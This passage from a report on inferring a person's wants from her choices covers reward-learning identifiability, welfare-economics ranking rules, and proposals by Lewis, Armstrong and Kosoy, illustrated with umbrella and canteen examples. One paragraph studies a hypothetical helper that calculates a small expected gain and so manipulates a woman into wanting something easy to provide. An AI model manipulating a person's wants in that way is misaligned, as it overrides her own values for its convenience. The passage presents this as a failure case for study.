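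The most important factor is therefore how much we can assume about her rewards before watching her. If we knew that every reward in the market example was between -10 and 10, shaping with an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of the market route by only about 0.1, too little to overturn a preference worth 1. In Lunar Lander, the observer knew everything about the reward function except one number. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may remove their bad cases, but point out that we must then be sure we haven't excluded the true one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and for measuring errors by ordinary distance.

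More evidence can sometimes replace assumptions. If λ = 1 and we observe the umbrella woman only when she believes the chance of rain is 0.5, and her log-odds of taking the umbrella are then 1, a = 2 and b = 0 fit, but so do a = 202 and b = 200. If her belief were really 0.49, the second pair would put her gain from taking the umbrella at −3 instead of 1. Adding a second observation, with log-odds of −1 at a belief of 0.1, leaves only a = 3.5 and b = 1.5. An observer who knows her decision rule for every belief can likewise rule out many extravagant reward functions, if he has roughly the right error model.

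### A clear answer can still be wrong

The observer may not notice that his model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model can explain any decision rule that gives every action some probability. If each belief and situation can have its own rewards, the logarithm of each action's probability always works as its reward, as with logit choice. A further convention, such as fixing the average reward in each situation, leaves exactly one reward function.

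For the woman who takes her umbrella 12% of the time because she overlooks it, this gives −2.1 for taking it and −0.1 for leaving it. These values are well defined, but they describe what a maximum-entropy agent would want if it behaved like her, which need not be what she wants. More data would only make them more precise. The paper's limits on estimation error apply to the distance between the estimate and this model-implied reward function, so they don't measure how far that function is from what she wants.

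Restricting the reward function makes some mistakes in the model of the person detectable. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulated 100 trips by a driver who paid too little attention to some obstacles, then fitted a standard model with unlimited attention, adjusting its rewards, precision, rate of random choices and discount factor. No setting could capture the driver's behaviour in that scenario. An observer would have learned that the model was wrong, but not what the driver wanted.

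The true reward function is rarely known for human data, so most tests on people can only check predictions or compare one model's inferences with another's. When Kim and colleagues allowed for limited foresight in people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway, the predictions improved, but the inferred rewards stayed consistent with those of the standard model. This suggests that in these two games, a mistake about how far ahead people look doesn't change the inferred rewards much. But the two models would also agree if they shared some other mistake. Both games had an official score, which on the highway grew with the square of the player's speed, but a player who was nervous about crashing may have wanted something else.

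## Can conflicting choices be summarised without a theory of mistakes?

Every method so far needs an error model, and a slightly wrong error model can give a badly wrong answer. Some economists try to do without one by looking for the ranking or utility function that best summarises a person's choice frequencies, without explaining why the choices conflict.

Suppose a canteen offers a man two of three dishes each day, and he chooses as follows:

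| Dishes on offer | How often he takes the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 88% | 2 |
| B or C | 73% | 1 |
| A or C | 50% | 0 |

A logit chooser whose choices matched the first two rows would have log-odds of 2 + 1 = 3 for A over C and would take A 95% of the time, but this man takes it half the time.

### Weighted counts of choices

Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, asked what a reasonable summary of such choices would look like. Their data are the frequencies with which a person chooses each option in each situation. A situation is a menu of options together with the way they are presented, such as their order in a list. A summary rule turns any such data into a complete and transitive ranking. Chambers and Hayashi put no conditions on the person, who may choose in any way at all. Their conditions apply to the rule:

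- Combination: if the rule ranks x at least as high as y on two sets of frequencies, it also does so on any mixture of them, and it ranks x strictly higher if it did so on either set. For example, if a man's weekday choices and his weekend choices both favour A over B, then all his choices together must favour A over B.
- Diversity: for any four options in any order, some pattern of choices would lead the rule to rank them in that order.
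- Continuity: if the rule ranks x strictly above y, a small enough change in the frequencies doesn't alter this.
- Binary independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on how often the person chooses x and y, not on how often they choose each of the other options.
- Binary monotonicity: suppose x ranks at least as high as y. If the person then chooses x more often in some situations and less often in none, and chooses y as often as before, x must rank strictly above y.
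- Strong dummy: x and y tie if the person chooses them equally often from the menus {x, y} and {x, y, z}, and never chooses either from any other menu.
- Proportionality: when choices between just x and y shift towards x, x gains as much as y loses.

The first three conditions already imply that an option's utility is a weighted sum of choice probabilities. However, the sum may include the probabilities of other options, so a ranking of apples and oranges could depend on how often the person chooses bananas. With all seven conditions, only the option's own probabilities count:

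U(x) = Σ w(x, θ) · P(x | θ), summed over the situations θ in which x is available.

P(x | θ) is the probability that the person chooses x in situation θ, and w(x, θ) is a positive weight. In a situation with two or three options, all the options have the same weight. Conversely, any rule that fits this whole description meets the theorem's conditions, as long as the weights vary enough to satisfy Diversity.

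The theorem requires at least four options, but three dishes are enough to show how the formula works. With equal weights, A scores 0.88 + 0.50 = 1.38, B scores 0.12 + 0.73 = 0.85, and C scores 0.27 + 0.50 = 0.77. Doubling the weight of a single row can change the ranking:

| Weights | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.77 | A, B, C |
| "A or C" counts double | 1.88 | 0.85 | 1.27 | A, C, B |
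| "B or C" counts double | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.04 | B, A, C |

We can't determine which weights to use from the man's choices, because his choices are the same in every row of this table. Chambers and Hayashi say the weights express a "prior view" of how important each choice is.

We can narrow down the weights by requiring that the names of the options make no difference. The weight then depends only on the size of the menu, so all three of the man's choices count equally and the ranking is A, B, C. But this requirement doesn't determine how to weigh menus of different sizes against each other. Chambers and Hayashi give the example of buying a present for a friend who takes x when the options are x and y, but takes y when z is also available. We should give the friend x if choices from two options count for more, and y if choices from three do. This problem disappears for someone who faces every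 menu and always follows one ranking, because any weights of this kind lead back to that ranking.

Chambers and Hayashi also suggest that choosing the last item on a list might deserve extra weight, because people are less likely to choose items near the end. That seems sensible, but it assumes something about what people overlook, which is already part of an error model.

### The ranking with the fewest reversals

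Another approach is to find the ranking that disagrees least with the choices. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), Apesteguia and Ballester measure disagreement by counting swaps. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that rank above the chosen one, since the chosen option would have to change places with each of them before the choice fitted the ranking. The total for a ranking is

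Σ f(M, x) · (number of options on menu M that rank above x),

where f(M, x) is the share of the data in which the person faces menu M and chooses x. The lowest total that any ranking achieves is the swaps index.

When every menu has two options, each swap is a choice of the lower-ranked option. Suppose the man faces each pair of dishes once, and chooses B over A 12% of the time, C over B 27% of the time and C over A 50% of the time. All three of these choices contradict the ranking A, B, C, so that ranking has an average of 0.89 swaps. The next best rankings are A, C, B and C, A, B, which average 1.35 swaps each.

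On larger menus, the index also reflects how bad a choice is. Apesteguia and Ballester applied it to an experiment in which 128 people, from three age groups, each chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy were perfectly consistent. One participant's choices were consistent except for two, but those two were bad enough to require five swaps in total. Another participant made three mild mistakes that required one swap each. The second participant would seem less consistent if we only counted the choices that don't fit, but the swaps index rates the first as less consistent.

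Three dishes have six possible rankings, but ten options have 3.6 million and twenty have over two quintillion. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the best ranking is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which economists also face when they order industries by which supplies which. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, though good approximations exist.

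If the person has a true ranking, the index will identify it provided the person chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. This is because any other ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order, and exchanging them lowers the total. Repeating such exchanges leads to the true ranking, which must therefore have the lowest total. Logit choosers meet the condition, but people who often fail to notice the best option may not.

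The answer also depends on how often the person faces each menu. In a version of one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, someone always makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice | Share of the data | Share if all menus are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 49% | 25% |
| y, z | y | 49% | 25% |
| x, y, z | y | 1% | 25% |
| x, z | z | 1% | 25% |

With the first set of shares, the closest ranking is x, y, z, which needs 0.02 swaps per choice. With the second set, it is y, z, x, which needs 0.25, compared with 0.5 for x, y, z. Option x moves from best to worst, although the person's choice from each menu is the same in both cases. An observer who knows the complete decision rule h knows these choices, but h doesn't specify how often each menu comes up. The observer therefore has to decide how much each menu should count, as with Chambers and Hayashi's weights.

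### From a ranking to utilities

A ranking of dishes doesn't tell us which gambles over those dishes a person would accept. To use the person's known beliefs, we can consider only rankings that an expected-utility maximiser with those beliefs could have, as Apesteguia and Ballester suggest in an appendix.

Suppose the umbrella woman wants the umbrella more as rain becomes more likely. Each possible ranking then corresponds to a switching point. If we give the three rows of her table equal weight, the reversals are:

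| Switching point | a:b | Reversals in three mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | more than 9:1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | between 1:1 and 9:1 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | between 1:9 and 1:1 | 1.12 |
| Above 0.9 | less than 1:9 | 1.88 |

The best fit puts a:b between 1:1 and 9:1. It can't be more precise, because in each of the three rows, the same action is best for every ratio in that range.

The restriction also requires treating one of Allais's choices as a mistake. Suppose someone takes option 1 over option 2 88% of the time and option 4 over option 3 73% of the time. By independence, option 1 is better than option 2 only if option 3 is better than option 4. Favouring options 1 and 3 gives 0.12 + 0.73 = 0.85 reversals, and favouring options 2 and 4 gives 0.88 + 0.27 = 1.15. The best fit therefore counts the choice of option 4 as the mistake, only because the person makes it less consistently.

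### Separating out the cycle

The fewest-reversals method only ranks the options, while the Hodge decomposition also gives each one a number. It treats the log-odds in each comparison as a flow between two options. Any set of flows splits in exactly one way into two parts. In the first part, each flow is the difference between the utilities of two options. The second part is cyclic, with as much flowing into each option as out of it.

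If we have a comparison for every pair, the utility of an option is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options:

- u(A) = (2 + 0)/3 = 2/3
- u(B) = (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3
- u(C) = (−1 + 0)/3 = −1/3

What these utilities don't explain is the cycle:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in utility | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
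| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

These utilities fit the log-odds as closely as any can by least squares. The squared log-odds add up to 5, of which the utilities account for 2 and the cycle for 3. The cycle accounts for more of the man's behaviour than the utilities do, which is a reason not to rely much on the utilities. A logit chooser with fixed utilities and precision would show no cycle.

Unlike the fewest-reversals ranking, these utilities can be calculated with simple arithmetic, even for thousands of options. The two methods also treat cycles differently. Suppose the man took A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. The decomposition would give all three dishes the same utility. The fewest-reversals method would leave the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB tied, so we would have to choose one arbitrarily.

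In the original example, the decomposition makes B and C equally good, while the equal-weight sums put B slightly ahead. The difference comes from the scale. If we replace each log-odds with a difference in probabilities, such as 88% − 12% for A over B, the decomposition gives the same utilities as the equal-weight sums, apart from their unit and zero point. Log-odds are the right scale if the man's errors follow the logit model, and probabilities are right if the chance of choosing an option rises in a straight line with its advantage. So to decide whether B is better than C, we need a view about how he makes errors. Log-odds also become infinite if he always makes the same choice from some pair, so we couldn't use them for many consistent people.

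### Accepting only unanimous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available, they leave the two unranked rather than weigh the conflicting choices against each other.

Maurice, for example, prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. Suppose he would stay at home given all three options. He never chooses Rome when he could stay at home, so home ranks above Rome. He never chooses the mountains when he could go to Rome, so Rome ranks above the mountains. But neither home nor the mountains ranks above the other, because he chooses the mountains when those are the only two options and home when Rome is also available.

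This kind of ranking can have gaps, but it can't go round in a circle. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, then a person with all three options could not choose any of them, because there would always be another option available that ranked above it. Since the person has to choose something, such a circle is impossible. (The proof needs a choice from every menu, which the decision rule h provides.)

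Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if a ranking never implies that a choice was a mistake, all its comparisons are already in theirs. Suppose another ranking puts x above y where theirs doesn't. The person must then sometimes choose y when x is available, and the other ranking implies that this choice is a mistake.

But this method gives no ranking for the man in the canteen, because he sometimes takes each dish over each of the others. It gives none for the umbrella woman either, because at every level of belief in her table she sometimes takes her umbrella and sometimes leaves it. A logit chooser has some chance of picking any option, and even one bad choice in a million is enough to leave two options unranked. Chambers and Hayashi object that such incomplete rankings often can't be used to give advice.

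Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking approaches the standard one as a person's departures from consistency become small. In their theorem, a departure is small if the chosen option is close to the best one available. The theorem therefore doesn't help with logit choosers, because choosing something terrible is a large departure even if it happens only once in a million times.

### Thresholds and exclusions

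To fix this, we could ignore rare exceptions and rank x above y if the person chooses y less than some fixed fraction of the time from every menu that contains x. If there are n options in total, a fraction of 1/n still rules out circles. Suppose there were a circle, and we offered the person a menu of just the options in it. They would choose each one less than 1/n of the time, so the probabilities would add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

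With three dishes, the threshold is one third. If the man also takes B and C less than a third of the time each when all three dishes are on offer, then A ranks above B and B above C, while A and C remain unranked. With a hundred options the threshold falls to 1%, so this guarantee is of little use when people choose noisily among many options. A looser threshold would rank more pairs but might produce circles.

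Bernheim and Rangel discuss a general rule of this kind, which they call preponderance. If someone ordinarily chooses x over y, the rule disregards the exceptions. They see two problems with it. First, there is no natural way to count how often a person would choose something, because we can create any number of slightly different versions of the same situation. Second, people may decide best in unusual conditions. The woman whose umbrella hangs behind the door notices it on only one morning in eight, so the rule would disregard the only choices that show what she wants.

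Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. For example, some American visitors to the UK look left before crossing the road and step out in front of traffic coming from the right. We wouldn't conclude that they want to be run over, because they weren't attending to the danger. Evidence for excluding a choice can come from a simple test of what the person knew, or from neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel had argued in earlier work that repeated drug use damages the way the brain predicts rewards when cues associated with the drug are present. They would therefore exclude choices made when those cues are present and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

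Excluding choices can only add to the ranking, since fewer choices are left to conflict. If we exclude the mornings when the forgetful woman doesn't notice her umbrella, her remaining choices at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 are unanimous. But we can do this only if we know when she noticed it, and we don't have that information for the woman in the original umbrella table.

Asking people which of their conflicting choices should count can't settle the conflict unless we have already decided that their answers outrank the choices they are about. Bernheim and Rangel point out that such an answer is just another choice. For example, a man may want one drink early in the evening and two after he has finished the first. He may tell us to trust his earlier choice if we ask him early on, and the later one if we ask him later.

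### A good fit to bad choices

If a person's choices are mistaken, a ranking that fits those choices well will contain the same mistakes. The forgetful woman takes her umbrella about 12% of the time, whether she believes the probability of rain is 0.5 or 0.9. With equal weights, leaving it scores 0.88 and taking it scores 0.12. The ranking with the fewest reversals puts leaving it first, and the log-odds of leaving it are 2. All three methods imply that she would rather leave her umbrella at home even when she expects rain.

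Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge a similar problem with addiction. Someone may keep taking a drug that harms them and that they would gladly give up, but a rule that meets Chambers and Hayashi's conditions will still rank the drug highly because the person chooses it so often.

Their defence is that we can't tell from choices whether a person makes mistakes or has no consistent preference at all. Even if we knew that someone was making mistakes, we would need information beyond the choices to understand and correct them. They therefore offer their ranking as a "suitable" guide to the person's welfare, not as the person's "true" preference. Bernheim and Rangel go further and argue that we should respect choices because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying aim. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends their approach on the ground that it avoids assumptions about people's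 objectives that may be impossible to verify.

How convincing this is depends partly on whether people have a consistent preference behind their choices, which many researchers doubt. If no such preference exists, a summary can't be wrong about it. But the forgetful woman does have one, and a helper who relied on these summaries would let her get wet.

The defence is right that no neutral method can identify mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies. But the summaries aren't neutral either. Binary monotonicity requires that choosing an option more often never counts against it. The swaps index finds a person's true ranking only if they choose better options more often than worse ones. Bernheim and Rangel assume that if a person never chooses one option over another, the first is not better than the second. All of these assumptions would be false for someone who always chose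 the option they liked less.

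## What further assumptions would pick out one utility function?

A person's beliefs and decisions fit any utility function, so every method has to add an assumption. A useful assumption rules out the degenerate explanations that she wants nothing, that she wants only to do exactly what she does, and that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. It should also work for the forgetful woman, who wants to stay dry but takes her umbrella only 12% of the time.

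### Interpreting Karl

The philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his movements and the workings of his brain. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Several of Lewis's principles concern Karl's language. If we already know his beliefs and treat speech as one more kind of action, two principles matter for finding his wants:

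- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and wants should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Charity: we should take Karl to believe and want what he ought to, by our lights, given the life he has led.

Karl can disagree with us under the principle of charity. Lewis supposed that people share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values, and differ mainly because they have lived different lives. If Karl grew up among dishonest weather forecasters, we should expect him to distrust forecasts.

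Rationalisation rules out that Karl wants nothing, since he would then have no reason to act. It also rules out that he wants the opposite of what he pursues. But it favours the view that he wants only to do exactly what he does, because every action would then serve his wants perfectly. We need charity to rule out that view, on the ground that no ordinary life would give someone such a want.

Rationalisation and charity can conflict when a person is inconsistent. When rain is likely, the forgetful woman acts on good reasons 88% of the time if she wants to get wet, but only 12% of the time if she wants to stay dry. Rationalisation favours saying she wants to get wet and charity favours saying she wants to stay dry, and there is no fixed rate for trading one principle against the other. For the woman in the original umbrella table, charity excludes very little. Sensible people differ in how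 much they mind carrying an umbrella, so one of us might have wants that fit any of the ratios 1:1, 7:3 and 9:1.

Lewis did not expect much ambiguity to remain. He wrote that if someone proved that his principles allowed two perfect solutions that differed in more than details, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This describes what a complete list would achieve, but gives no reason to think that one exists. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that requiring wants and beliefs to fit behaviour would leave radical ambiguity, and relied on charity to choose among the interpretations that fit.

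To apply charity, an observer needs to know the person's life history and have a view of what people ought to want. One objection is that the observer will mistake someone with unusual wants for someone who shares the observer's wants but pursues them badly. Lewis treated charity as a presumption that evidence can overturn, but it is hard to see what could overturn it when the evidence fits every utility function.

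### Predicting a person and satisfying her

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar method, but for predicting behaviour. To take what he called the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a strong Go program, whose next move would be very hard to work out from its circuits.

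In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replies that we take such a stance towards people for another reason, to find out what would satisfy them. All the degenerate explanations predict the woman's behaviour perfectly, so we can't use predictive success to decide which of them a helper should act on.

We predict our friends better when we have a good idea of what they want, so the two seem to go together. Armstrong attributes this to human empathy. People use much of the same mental machinery to understand their own and other people's goals and to predict what others will do. This machinery makes "she wants to stay dry but forgot her umbrella" an easy thought for us, but for an AI system without it, the same explanation might be more complicated than "everything she does is exactly what she wants". He compares this to explaining thunder, where an angry god is easier for us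 to imagine than electromagnetism but takes far more information to specify.

A reader of the essay objected that a preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is a fact about a person. The reader compared preferences to temperature. A scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others, so proving that many scales fit doesn't prove that temperature is subjective.

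Armstrong denied that an outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us, and thought it enough that we can find them in each other using empathy. The reader asked whether he would still deny this if the observer understood everything about conscious experience. If experience does settle what a person wants, there is a right answer, but the observer needs to know how things feel to her as well as her beliefs and decisions. The temperature comparison also implies that the observer needs further facts, since someone with only a column of readings from an unlabelled thermometer can't tell which end is hot without knowing something else, such as which reading came from a fire.

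### Looking inside the head

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. An appendix to their paper suggests a possible source for one of these assumptions.

Alice is playing poker against Bob and has three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

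The appendix then describes two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs make her call in this hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that Alice clearly wants money if she is running the first and clearly wants Bob if she is running the second.

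If we already know Alice's beliefs, we can tell these two stories apart without her program, because she expects to win in one and to lose in the other. But even if we know that she expects to win, she may want to lose and be bad at getting what she wants. Reading her program rules this out only if we assume that she wants an outcome when her program selects actions that it rates as likely to bring that outcome about. Most people would accept this assumption, but it is much more specific than a preference for simplicity. To use it, we also have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in her program represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no such labels.

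An assumption that only makes the degenerate explanations improbable may not protect the person from manipulation. Suppose a woman's life is worth 50 to her, and a helper could manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. By her original wants, the manipulated life would be worth 49.6. The helper is 99% sure that her original wants are the ones that count, but gives a 1% chance to whatever she does after the manipulation being what she truly wants, in which case that life would be worth 100. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 · 49.6 + 0.01 · 100, or about 50.1, which is more than 50, so the helper manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a very large reward makes up for a very small probability.

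### Building a utility function from mental comparisons

Armstrong developed the idea of looking inside the head into a research agenda, which he explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He assumes that a person's wants consist of the judgments she makes when she imagines a situation and thinks of it as good, bad, embarrassing and so on. He gives these judgments priority over what she says and does. When she knowingly lies, for example, what she says differs from what she privately thinks is better.

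Each judgment concerns a small part of the world. Someone going to the cinema may imagine the film with and without a friend beside her, and prefer the first. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, because it leaves out nearly everything else in the universe. His procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strongly she holds each one.
2. Ask short hypothetical questions to find preferences about situations she hasn't thought of.
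3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to cover every possible situation.
4. Give each group a weight and add them up. Preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so combine them in a way that doesn't sacrifice any of them entirely.
5. Adjust the weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

An earlier essay, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, works out the treatment of contradictions in more detail. Each value v that a person holds has a weight w(v), and it endorses or opposes each possible reward function R to a degree e(v, R). The combined utility function is

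u = Σ max(0, Σ w(v) · e(v, R)) · R,

where the inner sum covers her values and the outer sum covers the reward functions.

The essay's example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose that "I like eating bacon" has weight 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" has weight 0.8, and that each fully endorses its own reward function. He also holds "I'm not worried about my weight", with weight 0.5, which opposes the reward for slimness. Bacon then counts for 0.6 and slimness for 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3:

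| How often he eats bacon | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| At weekends | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A compromise does best. Armstrong thinks this will usually happen because people's wants are rarely exact opposites. If "I'm not worried about my weight" had weight 1, the total for slimness would be −0.2, and the formula would replace it with 0, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

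This procedure excludes all the degenerate explanations. People judge some imagined situations to be better than others, so they want something. Hardly anyone judges an imagined action to be good just because it is what she will in fact do. The forgetful woman judges getting soaked to be bad when she imagines it, so she wants to stay dry no matter how seldom she takes her umbrella. For the woman in the umbrella table, the ratio a:b would depend on how bad she judges getting soaked and carrying dead weight to be, and hardly at all on the table.

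These results come from assuming that her inner labels of good and bad mean what they seem to mean. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had located where human preferences reside "or where we can assume that human preferences reside". An observer would need to read those labels in her brain or infer them from what she says in conditions where people tend to be honest.

Armstrong worries less about contradictions in a person's preferences than about gaps in them. If voters elect a leader who then starts acting like a dictator, some people will see a tyrant to resist and others a bad government to vote out. A person who has never faced such a case may have no preference about it until someone describes it to her. The essay on resolving values gives the example of a man who may come to oppose liposuction if he first hears that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but accept it if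 he first hears that "efficient people can optimise". The essay proposes averaging his attitude over the ways he might come to think about it without undue influence. It doesn't define undue influence, and calls this a critical problem.

If he is equally likely to end up caring fully about something or not at all, averaging gives it half weight, which matches neither outcome. Some people would also reject any utility function simply because a machine computed it for them.

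*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection: utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale. A weighted sum always provides such a scale. Armstrong defends utility functions by arguing that someone without one can lose value for no gain, and that people who learn to edit their own minds will feel pressure towards having one. He wants to choose a good one before people's wants drift somewhere nobody intended. This is a reason to construct a utility function, but it doesn't show that the weights already exist.

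The procedure therefore constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, since different designers could group the preferences differently or choose different weights. Armstrong aims only for an adequate result, one that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and gives her strong values a strong influence. He rejects the more elegant goal of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her wants until they all support each other, because it is easiest to reach with very simple wants, so pursuing it could throw away much of what she cares about. *Full toy model for preference learning* tests most of the procedure on a simple invented agent with contradictory wants and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

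### Doing better than chance

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, has proposed a formula that doesn't depend on reading anyone's inner labels. It favours simple utility functions by which the person does improbably well. In this report's notation, the probability of a utility function u is proportional to

2^(−K(u)) / Pr[V(h′) ≥ V(h)].

K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program for u. V(h) is the expected utility, under u and the person's beliefs, of following her decision rule h. The rule h′ is drawn at random from some distribution ξ, so the denominator is the probability that a random rule does at least as well as hers. Taking logarithms gives a score of g − K(u) bits, where g = −log₂ Pr[V(h′) ≥ V(h)].

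To calculate g for the umbrella table, we assume that a random rule takes the umbrella in each row with a probability chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the three rows count equally. For the last line, we round all probabilities to whole percentages, which leaves about a million possible tables.

| Utility function | Random rules that do at least as well | g in bits |
|---|---|---|
| a:b = 7:3 | 4% | 4.6 |
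| a:b = 9:1 | 6.5% | 3.9 |
| a:b = 1:1 | 7.6% | 3.7 |
| The opposite of 7:3 | 96% | 0.1 |
| Zero for everything | 100% | 0 |
| 1 for matching her table exactly, otherwise 0 | One in a million | 20 |

The formula clearly favours one sign for her utilities, which simplicity alone couldn't do. The opposite of 7:3 takes about as long to describe as 7:3 but scores 4.5 bits lower, so it is about 23 times less probable. This difference comes from the assumption that people do better than chance by their own standards. If we reversed the inequality, the formula would favour the opposite function just as strongly.

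Ratios near 7:3 have the highest g, but the difference between 7:3 and 1:1 is less than one bit, so 1:1 would rank higher if its program were one bit shorter. We would need many more of her decisions to distinguish the two ratios.

The last line of the table is the idea that she wants only to do what she does. It gains 20 bits, but describing her choices takes about 20 bits, which cancels the gain. With more decisions, the two need not cancel. Suppose she faces a million yes-or-no decisions and a program of 100,000 bits produces all her answers. A rule that tosses a coin each time has one chance in 2^1,000,000 of matching her. The degenerate explanation, a utility function that rewards her for following her own program, therefore scores 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 900,000 bits. If her true utility function takes 1,000 bits to describe and she makes mistakes in 3% of equally important decisions,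 the true function scores only about 805,000 bits, less than the degenerate one.

We can prevent this by making ξ favour rules with short programs. If a rule has probability 2^(−K) when its shortest program is K bits long, then matching her rule gains about as many bits as describing it takes, so the degenerate function scores about 0. But a program only slightly longer than u can search through every plan and take the best according to u, and it does at least as well as she does. The chance that a random rule matches or beats her performance is therefore at least about 2^(−K(u)), so g is at most about K(u), and no utility function, including the true one, can score much above 0.

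Kosoy met this obstacle in an earlier measure of how goal-directed an agent is, and solved it by counting the time and memory a program uses, as well as its length, toward its complexity. She later added that a version that ignores time and memory can also make sense, but under that version only a rule that no program can compute would count as perfectly goal-directed. In chess, a program that defines checkmate and searches every possible game needs only a few lines, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe. A good player's rule takes much more space to describe but runs quickly. Once slow programs count as complex, few rules of low complexity do as well as the player's, so the goal of winning gets a high score. The goal of making exactly the player's moves still scores about 0, because checking whether a move is the player's is as complex as running the player's rule.

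To use this formula, the observer needs her complete decision rule, a programming language, and a penalty for each unit of time and memory. Her behaviour does not determine these penalties. No one has calculated the score for a real person. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts the maximum causal entropy model to the related task of measuring how goal-directed a system is with respect to a known utility function or a class of candidates. It includes algorithms and small-scale experiments.

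The formula can fail for people whose mistakes are worse than chance. Suppose the forgetful woman's ratio is 7:3, and consider only the days when she thinks rain has probability 0.5 or 0.9. If she wants to stay dry, 96% of random rules do at least as well as hers, but if she wants to get wet, only 4% do. On this evidence, the formula wrongly infers that she wants to get wet. A defender could reply that the formula should cover all her decisions at once. She also shelters in doorways and buys waterproof boots, and a simple wish to stay dry would explain those choices, though it would lose a few bits on the umbrella. That reply works for a mistake in one part of life, but not for someone who is usually worse than chance at getting what she wants.

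Christiano raised a different doubt about an early version of the idea, asking Kosoy what it would infer if the "person" were a committee. Kosoy answered that if the members cooperate so well that none could gain without another losing, some weighted sum of their utility functions explains what they do. Christiano replied that hardly any real committee has reached such a compromise, and that finding one seems to require working out how the members would deliberate. The same problem may arise for a person with conflicting wants.

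### Inferring wants from other wants

All these proposals start from decisions or thoughts about the outcome in question. But we can also infer what people want from other things they want. For example, we are confident that strangers don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even though we have never seen them near one, because they want things such as staying healthy. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that most human wants depend on other wants in this way, and that an AI system could use this structure to predict what people want in situations that have never occurred.

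His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A standard program for inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine will help. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much she wants o for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x that she thinks o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o comes about, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and that she thinks the vaccine reduces her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. The impact is −5 − (−20) = 15, so she will get the vaccine if the trouble of doing so costs her less than 15. If she believed that she was immune to flu, the impact would be 0.

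When we know a person's beliefs, we have all the probabilities in this formula, so we can calculate her other wants from a few basic ones. Suppose we infer from the umbrella woman's decisions about clothes and trains that arriving at work looking presentable is worth 10 to her. She thinks her chance of this on a wet day is 90% with an umbrella and 20% without, so a is 10 · (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. We infer from other decisions that a sore shoulder is worth −6 to her, and she thinks carrying the umbrella gives her a 50% chance of one, so b is 6 · 0.5 = 3. This gives a ratio of 7:3 without using the umbrella table, and we can treat the table's failure to fit a straight line as error.

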